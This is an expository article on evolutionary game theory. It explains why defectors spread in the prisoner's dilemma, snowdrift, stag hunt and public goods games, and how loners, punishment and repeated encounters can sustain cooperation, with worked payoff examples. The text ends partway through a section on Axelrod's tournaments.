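# Social dilemmas in evolutionary game theory: why defection spreads and when the structure of interaction lets cooperation survive

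## Social dilemmas and how evolution is modelled

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual does better by not cooperating, although everyone would do better if all cooperated. In a shared flat, for example, all the tenants enjoy a clean kitchen, but without clear rules each of them has a reason to leave the cleaning to the others. If they all do so, the kitchen stays dirty and every tenant is worse off than if they had taken turns. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, give this example and one from biology, in which an animal's warning call helps its group survive but puts the caller at greater risk.

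Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. The classical theory, which took shape between the 1920s and the 1950s, assumes rational players who reason about each other's reasoning. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption and studies which behaviours become common in a population when individuals with successful ones leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Cooperation is its largest subject. Among 7,758 papers from 1980 to 2021 that Traulsen and Glynatsi surveyed, about a fifth had it as a keyword, more than any other word. It gets this attention because cooperation dies out in the simplest models, yet genes, cells, animals and people cooperate all the time.

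### Three games with two choices

In the simplest dilemmas, two players each either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The order of these four payoffs determines the kind of dilemma, and *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) lists three orders that make up the standard set.

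| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | defect | cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | cooperate | defect |

If R exceeds T and S exceeds P, cooperating is the best reply to everything and no dilemma remains.

Definitions of a social dilemma differ slightly. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, define it as a game in which defectors can exploit cooperators and evolution settles at a lower average payoff than a population of cooperators would receive. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, require only that at least one of the states in which evolution can come to rest be worse for everyone than some other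 outcome. Their definition fits the stag hunt better, because defecting in that game is the better choice only against other defectors. Even "cooperation" has no clear-cut mathematical definition, according to work summarised by Hilbe, Kleshnina and Staňková (2023) in *Evolutionary Games and Applications*. This matters little with two players and two choices, but more in groups such as the five tenants of a flat, whose dilemma is usually modelled as a public goods game.

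The running example here is the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma with only two parameters. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing but still receives b if the other player cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector the cooperator gets −1 and the defector 3. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes the same game with money. Two people decide, separately and anonymously, whether to give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 to themselves. Each does better by keeping the 5 dollars, whatever the other does. Sigmund adds that kindness does not remove the dilemma, because the payoffs represent each player's full order of preferences, which may already include concern for the other person.

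### Payoff as offspring, payoff as imitators

Biologists applied game theory to evolution to solve a puzzle about animal fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks do not strike an opponent that has turned its unprotected side to them. Biologists had explained such restraint as good for the species. But an individual that fought without restraint should win more fights and more mates, so its offspring should spread even if this harmed the species.

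Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked for an explanation of harmless fighting in its benefit to the individual. Their payoffs measured how much a contest added to an animal's reproductive success: 60 for winning, −100 for a serious injury, and smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. A computer simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. These included Hawk, which always fights dangerously; Mouse, which never does and flees from an opponent that does; and Retaliator, which fights harmlessly but hits back. In a population of Mice, a Hawk averaged 80.0 and a Mouse 29.0, so Hawks would spread. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so that population would not be stable either. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy did better than Retaliator.

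From this came the field's best-known concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy. Roughly, it is a strategy such that, once most of a population has adopted it, no mutant strategy has higher reproductive fitness. The exact definition compares a resident strategy with each possible mutant. A resident is stable if it does better against residents than the mutant does. If the two tie there, the resident must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. The tie-break matters because a rare mutant meets almost nobody but residents at first, and if it does equally well it can become more common by luck until mutants start to meet. (Retaliator itself stumbles over this clause. Retaliators and Mice never provoke one another, every pairing of the two averages 29.0, and nothing stops Mice from drifting in.)

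In the donation game, defection is evolutionarily stable because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1 while the defectors get 0. Cooperation is not evolutionarily stable because a lone defector among cooperators gets 3 while the cooperators get 2.

Payoff can represent how often a strategy is copied as well as how many offspring an individual has. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish genetic evolution, where individuals inherit their strategy, from cultural evolution, where they copy others who are doing well. Copying takes very little intelligence, and in the simplest case the mathematics is the same for both. However, Traulsen and Glynatsi warn that behavioural experiments suggest people revise their choices quite differently from the imitators in the models, so a model's predictions about students in a laboratory deserve less trust than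 its predictions about bacteria.

### Why defectors take over a mixed population

Evolutionary stability applies to a population at rest and doesn't explain how the population gets there. Hilbe and colleagues point out that some games have several stable strategies, some have none, and some have one that evolution cannot reach. Modelling that process requires an equation of motion, usually the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) presents it as the assumption that a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff.

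Take a very large mixed population, meaning one in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and let x be the share of cooperators. Any individual's partner is a cooperator with probability x. So, on average,

- a cooperator earns bx − c,
- a defector earns bx,
- the population earns x(bx − c) + (1 − x)bx = (b − c)x.

Putting the cooperator's payoff and the average into the replicator equation gives

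dx/dt = x[(bx − c) − (b − c)x] = −c·x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any starting point. It does not depend on the benefit b, because cooperators and defectors in a mixed population receive help equally often. Raising b from 3 to 300 increases both types' payoffs by the same amount, so their payoffs still differ only by the cost.

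The equation implies that the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by e^(−ct) over a time t. For cooperators to fall from 99% to 1% of the population, this ratio must fall from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. With c = 1, that takes ln 9,801, or about 9.2 time units, where one unit is the time in which a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies a ratio by about 2.7. Cooperators reach 50% after about 4.6 units.

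The average payoff in this example is 2x, and it falls from 1.98 to 0.02 over the same period. A defector always earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in the same population, but the spread of defectors steadily lowers the average payoff. A cooperator earns 1.97 when cooperators make up 99% of the population, while a defector earns only 0.03 when defectors make up 99%. Individual and collective interests conflict here, so the population becomes poorer without any individual making a mistake.

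Fisher's fundamental theorem, a classic result of population genetics, states that average fitness rises under constant selection, where a type's fitness does not depend on the other types present. In a game, fitness does depend on the other types, so the theorem does not apply and selection can lower average fitness. Nowak makes this point in *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* and concludes that cooperation in a mixed population "needs help" from some further mechanism, such as repeated meetings, reputation or a network.

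### A stable mixture and a threshold

The prisoner's dilemma is the harshest of the three games. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift that blocks the road. Clearing it costs c, and getting home is worth b to each driver. If both shovel, they split the cost and each get b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get 0. When b > c, shovelling alone beats being stuck, so a rare cooperator among defectors does well.

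By the same calculation as before, the two strategies earn equal payoffs when the share of cooperators is 1 − c/(2b − c). Cooperators do better than defectors when they are rarer than that and worse when they are more common, so the population returns to this mixture. With b = 3 and c = 1, the share is 80% and the average payoff is 2.4, slightly below the 2.5 that everyone would get if all shovelled. Higher costs make the loss serious. In a version that Sigmund gives, the benefit is 40 dollars and the cost 30; cooperators settle at 40%, and the average payoff is 16 dollars, compared with 25 under universal cooperation. If the cost rises above b but stays below 2b, a person who shovels alone does worse than if nobody shovelled, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

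The stag hunt is named after two hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Iyer and Killingback describe a version with two people in a rowing boat. If both row, they arrive in time for a party, which is worth 2b to each. If only one rows, they arrive late, which is worth b/2 to each. Rowing reduces the rower's payoff by c. With b = 4 and c = 3, each gets 5 if both row and 0 if neither does. If only one rows, the rower gets −1 and the passenger 2.

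The replicator equation now has two stable outcomes, everyone rowing and everyone idle, with a threshold between them at 25% rowers. Rowing spreads to everyone if it starts above the threshold and disappears if it starts below. Raising the cost to 5 moves the threshold to 75%. Cooperation can now sustain itself once it is common, but the open question is how it becomes common in the first place.

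It is often hard to establish which of the three games a given animal or microbe is playing, because this requires measuring four payoffs and ranking them. Perc and Szolnoki therefore recommend testing any proposed mechanism for cooperation on more than one game. This advice is sound because limiting interactions to neighbours helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but can hurt them in the snowdrift game.

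### Small populations and luck

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, in which chance averages out. Real populations are finite, so a disadvantageous type sometimes takes over by chance. The standard model for this is the Moran process, which comes from population genetics. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, reproduces, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random, so the population size N never changes. Without mutation, the process ends only when all individuals are of the same type.

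The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy eventually takes over the whole population. In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, worked it out for games between two strategies. Let q₁ be the fitness of a resident divided by that of a mutant when there is one mutant, q₂ the same ratio when there are two, and so on. The fixation probability is

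1 / (1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + q₁q₂q₃ + …),

where the last term multiplies all N − 1 ratios together. If the game makes no difference to fitness, every ratio is 1 and the result is 1/N. This also follows without algebra: when nobody has an advantage, each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of the eventual population. The number 1/N serves as the yardstick. Selection favours a strategy's takeover if its fixation probability is above 1/N and opposes it if below.

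A game rarely accounts for all of an individual's fitness. The strength of selection, δ, sets how much the game's payoff matters, for instance through fitness = 1 − δ + δ × payoff. Weak selection means that δ is very small. In a mixed population of 100 playing the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator has about a 0.95% chance of taking over at δ = 0.001, slightly below the 1% expected without selection. At δ = 0.01, its chance is about 0.57%, while a lone defector among cooperators has a chance of about 1.6%. Selection still favours defection, but a lone mutant of either type is unlikely to take over.

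A mutant can also get past a threshold by chance. Nowak and colleagues proved that, under weak selection in a large population, a single mutant in a stag-hunt-type game is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if the threshold is below one third. The rowers with the 25% threshold have this advantage in any population larger than 11, but those with the 75% threshold do not. Chance matters less in the snowdrift game. A finite population must eventually become uniform, but the time this takes grows exponentially with its size, as Traulsen and Hauert note. As N grows without limit, the Moran process approaches the replicator equation, which is why *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), a study of behaviour in queues, can treat the two as counterparts.

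Theorists like weak selection because it makes exact answers possible. They start from the fully understood neutral case and calculate the effect of adding slight selection. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) write in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that for stronger selection the calculations grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In their simulations of 10,000 players on a grid, the population drifted quickly to uniformity with selection at 0.01, but cooperators and defectors continued to coexist when selection was ten times stronger. Theorems about weak selection therefore show the direction in which slight selection pushes a population, and extending them to strong selection takes separate evidence.

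### Neighbours, update rules and assortment

Most individuals interact repeatedly with a few others and rarely with anyone else. A network represents this by giving each individual a position and linking it to its neighbours. The number of neighbours is the individual's degree, written k. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006), each individual plays the game with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. In the running example, a cooperator with four neighbours, two of them cooperators, earns 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2, and a defector in the same position earns 6.

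A model of evolution on a network must also include an update rule, which specifies who competes with whom. Under death-birth updating, as Ohtsuki and Nowak define it, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. Under birth-death updating, an individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under imitation updating, a random individual either keeps its strategy or adopts a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness.

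Under another common rule, pairwise comparison, an individual compares itself with one other and copies it with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. In the version that physicists favour, with δ = 1, the probability of copying someone who earns 1 more is 73%, and for someone who earns 1 less it is 27%. Under weak selection, with δ = 0.01, the probability of copying the better-off individual is only 50.25%. In a large mixed population, the choice of rule makes little difference to the fate of cooperators in the donation game, but on a network it can determine whether they have any chance of succeeding.

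A network can change whom a cooperator meets. Assortment is the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Doebeli and Hauert regard it as the essential feature of any mechanism that supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the donation game shows why. Suppose that 60% of a cooperator's partners are cooperators, but only 20% of a defector's. The cooperator earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and the defector earns 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so cooperation spreads. The benefit b cancelled out in the mixed population, but it affects the comparison here because cooperators receive more of it than defectors do. Cooperators earn more whenever the gap between the two percentages is larger than c/b. In this example the gap is 40 points and c/b is one third, whereas in a mixed population the gap is zero.

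## The public goods game: free riding, abstaining and punishing

In the donation game, a player helps one other player. The public goods game models help that benefits a whole group, including the helper, such as cleaning a shared kitchen or digging an irrigation ditch. Each member of a group of size G either puts 1 unit into a common pool or keeps it. Every member then gets an equal share of r times the pool, whether or not they contributed.

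Each unit put in the pool becomes r units, which the G members share equally, so the contributor gets back r/G. If r is below G, the contributor loses 1 − r/G whatever the others do. The group gains r − 1 from each unit contributed, so it profits if r is above 1. When r is between 1 and G, each member does better by free riding, although all do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does.

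If r = 3 and G = 5, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.4 net and gives 0.6 to each of the other four members.

| Other members who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff from free riding | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Free riding pays 0.4 more than contributing in every column. But a free rider gets the 2.4 on the right only when the other four members contribute, so only one member can get it. If all five free ride, each gets the 0 on the left.

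A contribution works like a donation to G − 1 people at once. With two players and r = 1.5, the game is a donation game with c = 0.25 and b = 0.75, which has the same ratio b/c as the running example. In a mixed population, defectors spread as they do in the donation game. They earn 1 − r/G more than contributors on average, so the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −(1 − r/G)·x(1 − x). With r = 3 and G = 5, contributors fall from 99% to 1% of the population in about 23 time units.

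The loss from contributing grows with group size. If r stays at 3, a contributor loses 0.25 in a group of four and 0.7 in a group of ten. In a group of two, the contributor gains 0.5, so there is no dilemma.

People in laboratory experiments initially invest more than the equation predicts. In a common version, six players can each invest a dollar, the experimenter triples the pool, and every dollar invested returns 50 cents to the investor. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, note that many players invest substantial amounts at first, but that investment drops to zero within a few rounds.

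### Benefits with a threshold

In the linear game, every contribution adds the same amount, but many real public goods behave differently. Tumour cells, for example, release growth factors that neighbouring cells can also use. *Public Goods Games in Disease Evolution and Spread* (Morison, Fic and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit of such substances as an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If the steep part becomes a step, the good exists only when enough members contribute.

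When a public good requires a minimum number of contributors, a contribution changes the outcome only if it brings the group up to that minimum. Suppose a group of five needs at least three contributors to produce a good worth 3 to each member, and contributing costs 1 even if the good isn't produced. A member gains 2 by contributing if exactly two of the other four contribute, and loses 1 otherwise. So a member can expect to gain by contributing if the chance that exactly two others contribute is above one third.

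In a mixed population with a share x of contributors, that chance is 6x²(1 − x)², which exceeds one third only when x lies between 38% and 62%. Contributors die out if they start below 38%, and their share settles at 62% if they start above it. The game therefore has both the threshold of the stag hunt and the stable mixture of the snowdrift game. At the stable mixture, each member averages about 1.5, compared with 2 if everyone contributed. If the finished good is worth less than about 2.7 to each member, contributing earns less than defecting at every value of x, and defectors take over as in the linear game.

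Vaccination is one such case. Once enough people are immune, typically around 90%, herd immunity protects everyone, and an individual may then see more risk in the vaccine than in the disease. Morison and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Bauch and Earn in which people weigh these two perceived risks selfishly. The predicted uptake falls short of the level needed to eradicate the disease, whatever relative risk people attach to the vaccine.

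### The option to stay out

In the games above, everyone has to play. Hauert and colleagues added a third strategy, the loner, who declines the game and receives a small fixed income σ. This is more than the 0 each member of an all-defector group gets and less than the r − 1 each member of an all-contributor group gets. From time to time, G random individuals are invited to play. Those who accept form a group, but anyone who is the only one to accept also gets σ. Players have no memory, cannot recognise defectors and cannot choose their partners.

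With r = 3, G = 5 and σ = 1, the population cycles as in rock, paper, scissors. When nearly everyone contributes, defectors earn 0.4 more than contributors, so defectors spread. When nearly everyone defects, the game yields almost nothing, less than a loner's payoff of 1, so loners spread. When nine in ten people are loners, about two thirds of those who accept an invitation to play find no partner and get σ, but most of the others end up in a group of two. In a pair, a contributor gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed, and two contributors earn 2 each, twice a loner's payoff, so contributors spread. Groups then grow larger, and defectors regain their advantage.

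Contributors can earn more than defectors on average even though the defector does better within any mixed pair, earning 1.5 against the contributor's 0.5. If half of those who play are contributors, a contributor earns 2 or 0.5 with equal chance, an average of 1.25, while a defector earns 1.5 or 0, an average of 0.75. Contributors earn more because a contributor's group always contains at least one contributor, while a defector's may contain none. Hauert and colleagues point out that this is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are pooled. It is also a form of assortment, which small group size alone produces.

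A group of two is the smallest there is, so contributing can pay for itself only if r/2 is above 1. This is why r must be greater than 2. If it is not, the population consists almost entirely of loners for long periods, interrupted by brief bursts of cooperation. If it is, there is a share of loners above which contributors earn more than defectors. Writing z for the share of loners, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, derived the average advantage of defectors over contributors:

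1 + (r − 1)z^(G−1) − (r/G)(1 − z^G)/(1 − z).

With r = 3 and G = 5, a defector's expected payoff advantage over a cooperator is 0.4 when there are no loners, and it falls to zero when loners make up about 46% of the population. With G = 10, it reaches zero at about 76% loners, since more people have to stay out before groups are small enough for cooperators to do as well as defectors.

The cycle raises incomes surprisingly little. When a share f of a group's players contribute, the group's average payoff is f(r − 1), whatever its size. Loners therefore lose ground when f(r − 1) is above σ and gain ground when it is below. These gains and losses cancel over a complete cycle, so f must average σ/(r − 1), which is one half in the example and one third if r rises to 4. A more productive public good therefore supports a larger share of free riders, which cancels the extra yield.

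Over time, all three strategies average a payoff of exactly σ, the same as if the public goods game had never existed. Hauert and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's country in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where one must run to stay in place. The option to abstain does prevent universal defection, where everyone would get 0.

Small changes in the model's assumptions can change the cycle. Under the replicator equation, the cycles are closed loops whose size depends only on where the population started. If players instead copy anyone who is doing better, the oscillations settle into a stable cycle. If they switch to whatever is currently the best reply, the oscillations die down and the three types coexist in fixed proportions. *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates* (2008) reports that the oscillations also weaken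 when players adapt at different speeds. The three types coexist in all these variants, so coexistence is a safer prediction than the cycle.

Experiments with people fit this interpretation. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski observed the oscillations in a 2003 experiment, which EvoLudo's tutorial site *Volunteering in Public Goods games* cites as confirmation of the model. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) describes a later experiment in which 90 undergraduates at Wenzhou University played in groups of five and could abstain. Contributors, defectors and loners coexisted widely.

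### Paying to punish

Abstaining works even when nobody knows who the free riders are. If the members of a group do know, they can stop contributing, but in a group of more than two this also hurts the other contributors. A fine can target the free rider alone.

An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter set off most of the research on this subject. Students played in groups of four. Each received 20 money units per round, and every unit invested returned 0.4 units to each of the four members. They played six rounds this way and six with an added stage in which, after seeing what the others had invested, a player could pay 1 unit to take 3 units away from someone else. The experimenters formed new groups after every round so that no two players met twice. If punishment made a free rider invest more, the benefit would therefore go to that player's later groups and not to the punisher.

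A player interested only in money would never punish under these rules. Sigmund's review of such experiments, *Punish or perish*, reports that average contributions were slightly above 50% of the endowment without punishment and close to 60% with it. Over successive rounds, contributions declined without punishment and climbed towards the maximum with it. Players mostly punished defectors.

The payoffs in a single round show why fines work. Suppose three members invest all 20 units and the fourth invests nothing. Each investor ends up with 24 units and the free rider with 44, which is 12 more than the 32 the free rider would have had by investing. If each investor then spends 2 units on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and ends up with 26, which is less than 32. The investors are left with 22 each.

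Punishment lowers the income of both the punisher and the punished, and Sigmund notes that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in those without. Once most players cooperate, there should be little left to punish, and the threat alone might suffice. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, an experimental paper from 2024, cites evidence that groups need many interactions before they recoup the cost. Comparing income over only six rounds therefore somewhat understates the benefits of punishment, though the result is still relevant to groups that stay together only briefly.

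### The second-order free rider

An investor in this example who leaves the fining to the other two keeps 24 units, while the punishers keep 22. Fining is itself a public good because everyone benefits when group members behave better, so investors who don't punish free ride on those who do. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

It has two halves, as Sigmund explains. Let r = 3 and G = 5 again, and let a punisher pay 0.3 to fine a defector 1. A lone punisher among four defectors gets −0.4 from the game and pays 1.2 for fines, a total of −1.6. Most defectors never meet the punisher and get 0, so punishers cannot start to spread among defectors.

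When punishers are common, a lone defector among four of them gets 2.4 from the game but loses 4 in fines, so defectors soon die out. But in a group without defectors, a contributor who never punishes earns 2, the same as the punishers, so non-punishers can become more common by chance. Whenever a defector appears, a non-punisher earns 0.3 more than a punisher in the same group. Eventually there are too few punishers to deter anyone, and defectors take over.

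Fining the non-punishers as well creates third-order free riders, who leave others to pay for those fines, and the same problem recurs at each further level. Also, if nobody defects, players cannot tell contributors who would punish from those who would not.

### From abstaining to punishing

Loners help here. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) models a mixed population of 100 individuals, each a contributor, defector, loner or punisher, with the payoffs of the example above and σ = 1. James Fowler had proposed the idea earlier, in a model that let a single contributor play the game alone. Individuals imitate those who do well, and very rarely someone tries a strategy at random. Between these random trials one type takes over completely, so the population is nearly always uniform. The result of interest is therefore how much time it spends in each uniform state.

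| Version of the game | Punishers | Contributors who do not punish | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional, and punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

The fixation probabilities explain the 72%. A single loner takes over a population of defectors with a probability of 25%, because it earns 1 and they earn 0. A single contributor takes over a population of loners with a probability of 7%, whether or not it punishes, because there are no defectors to punish. A single defector takes over a population of non-punishing contributors with a probability of 8%. Punishers can be replaced only through drift. A non-punishing contributor among them has no advantage, so it takes over with the neutral probability of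 1/N, or 1%. The population therefore leaves the punishers' state much more slowly than any other, and after each collapse loners replace the defectors and punishers can take over again.

If playing is compulsory, a population has no way out of universal defection. When playing is optional and punishers fine loners as well as defectors, the punishers' chance of taking over a population of loners drops from 7% to 0.5%, and the share of time they dominate drops to 40%. Fining contributors who fail to punish makes almost no difference, because they are rarely present alongside both punishers and defectors.

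This answer applies only to some public goods. First, people who stay out must get nothing from the good. Raiders can keep stolen cattle to themselves, but a successful defence of the village also protects those who stayed at home. Second, a loner must earn more than a defector in a group of defectors. This is true when joining a hunt means giving up a day's gardening, because a party of idlers brings back no meat. It is false when hunters carry their kill back to camp, since a defector can then tend the garden and ask for meat in the evening. Third, two contributors must be able to do as well per head as a large group, which is not the case in whaling or building a fort. Hauert and colleagues name the climate as a public good from which nobody can withdraw, and their model predicts widespread defection there.

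### Paying for punishment in advance

In peer punishment, members of a group fine defectors after the game. In pool punishment, they pay into a fund before the game, much as taxpayers finance a police force, and the fund then fines the defectors. Pool punishment at first seems worse, because paying into the fund is a dilemma of the same kind as paying into the common pool, as *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* observes. It is also wasteful when nobody defects. If the fee is 0.3 and all five members contribute, those who pay the fee earn 1.7 and a contributor who skips it earns 2. Peer punishers in the same group would earn 2, since they pay only when there is someone to fine.

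The fund has the advantage of exposing second-order free riders. Even when everyone contributes to the public good, it is clear who has not paid the fee, so the fund can fine them too. A fine of more than 0.3 makes skipping the fee unprofitable. Sigmund and colleagues compared the two systems in 2010 and found that peer punishers do better than pool punishers if second-order free riders go unpunished, but worse if the system fines them. A population with the fund has a lower income but a more stable order.

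Experiments suggest how a group could get from one system to the other. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, gave group members different costs of punishing. Without discussion, groups tended to leave punishment to the member best able to do it, even when that member lost money by punishing. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players transfer their power to punish to someone else. Peer punishment failed to overcome free riding in this experiment, but groups that could transfer the power sustained cooperation. Contributors who did not want to punish, the second-order free riders, helped sustain it by handing their power to those who did.

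### Fines for contributors

The models above assume that punishers aim at free riders. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2008 by running the same experiment with university students in 16 cities. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the students played ten rounds in anonymous groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a pool that grew by a factor of 1.6. In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly fined those who had contributed little. In Athens, Riyadh and Muscat, they also frequently fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which researchers call antisocial punishment.

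Some of the antisocial punishment was probably revenge by free riders on those they suspected of having fined them. It undoes the effect of the fines described earlier, because fining contributors raises the cost of contributing, and equal fines on both types leave the incentive to free ride unchanged. In the cities with the most antisocial punishment, the option to punish raised contributions little or not at all.

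This is awkward for the theory, because the 2007 model admits only one kind of punisher, a contributor who fines defectors. Each of the three types (contributor, defector, loner) could fine or spare each of the three types, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. When theorists let all 24 compete, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and strategies that fine contributors became common over a wide range of parameters. This happens because contributors, who can invade a population of loners in the earlier cycle, cannot easily do so if the loners fine them. Any common type can protect itself in this way. The success of punishers in the 2007 model therefore depends heavily on leaving out the other strategies. Volunteering alone still prevents universal defection, but to show that it leads to cooperation enforced by fines, theorists must also explain why people fine free riders rather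 than contributors.

### Does anyone punish like this outside the laboratory?

In economic games, people in many small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherer ones, have paid to punish others. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports this evidence along with critics' objection that field workers rarely see anyone in such societies make a real sacrifice to punish an offence against somebody else. The games show that people will fine others when they can do so cheaply, safely and anonymously, but they provide much less evidence about whether cooperation in villages depends on such punishment.

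*Do humans really punish altruistically* also challenges the laboratory evidence, with an experiment designed to rule out artefacts that might have produced the earlier results. Victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not. This bears only partly on the public goods game, because every member of the group is a victim of the free rider. Fehr and Gächter's participants may well have punished out of anger at their own loss. That would be enough to raise contributions, but it would give less support to the idea that people have evolved to enforce norms on behalf of others.

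*Perceived Shared Condemnation* reports that field research finds punishment essential for cooperation, but that people keep its cost down by coordinating. Each person punishes an offender only if enough others are willing to join in, so nobody bears much of the cost and the punishers' disadvantage almost vanishes. This would remove most of the second-order problem. It would also mean that the standard model, in which each punisher acts alone and bears the full cost, describes an unusual situation.

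People might also use a cheaper sanction than a fine, such as a rebuke. In the 2024 experiment on expressed disapproval, disapproval alone sustained cooperation less well over the long term than costly punishment did. Outside the laboratory, though, a free rider rebuked in front of the neighbours can lose future help, a risk that members of anonymous experimental groups don't face.

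## Repeated encounters: from Axelrod's tournaments to extortion and generosity

Withdrawing help is a cheaper sanction than a fine, because the person who withdraws it saves the cost of helping. Between two individuals who keep meeting, it also hurts only the one who defected, and there is nobody else to whom either could leave the job of punishing. Cooperation that rests on this threat is called direct reciprocity. (In cooperation based on reputation, third parties decide whom to help.)

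The biologist Robert Trivers introduced the idea in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). He modelled how selection can work against cheaters, who accept help without returning it. He applied the model to humans, the warning calls of birds and cleaning symbioses, in which small fish eat the parasites off larger ones. A large fish that ate its cleaner would have to find another to remove its parasites.

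### How much repetition is enough

Suppose that after each round of the donation game, the same two players meet for another round with probability w, the continuation probability. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or 10 if w = 0.9. The players don't know which round is the last. If they did, they could defect in it without facing retaliation. Cooperating in the round before would then do nothing to secure cooperation in the last, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that rational players defect throughout a game of known length.

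The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the expected totals over a whole encounter are:

| Payoff to | against tit for tat | against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 20 | −1 |
| Constant defector | 3 | 0 |

A constant defector gains 3 from tit for tat in the first round and nothing afterwards, while two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 in each of ten rounds. In general, a rare defector gains no advantage over tit for tat if (b − c)/(1 − w) is at least b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b. A player who helps now loses c and gains b in the next round with probability w, so wb must at least equal c. In the example, w must be at least one third, which means an average of at least one and a half rounds. At exactly one third, the two strategies do equally well against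 tit for tat, but the defector does better against other defectors. The rule for direct reciprocity, as Nowak gives it, is therefore the strict inequality w > c/b.

The rule protects tit for tat only once it is common. Constant defectors are also stable, because a lone tit-for-tat player among them loses 1 in the first round with each opponent. Repetition thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. At w = 0.9, tit for tat spreads from any share above one eighteenth (about 5.6%). If w is above 0.6, the threshold is below one third, low enough for weak selection to favour even a single tit-for-tat mutant in a large population.

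### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat might meet endlessly many strategies besides constant defection. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod set up a tournament to find a good all-round strategy. He invited scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs, and 14 entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each, and two that always defected 200 each. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to make the scores more reliable, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

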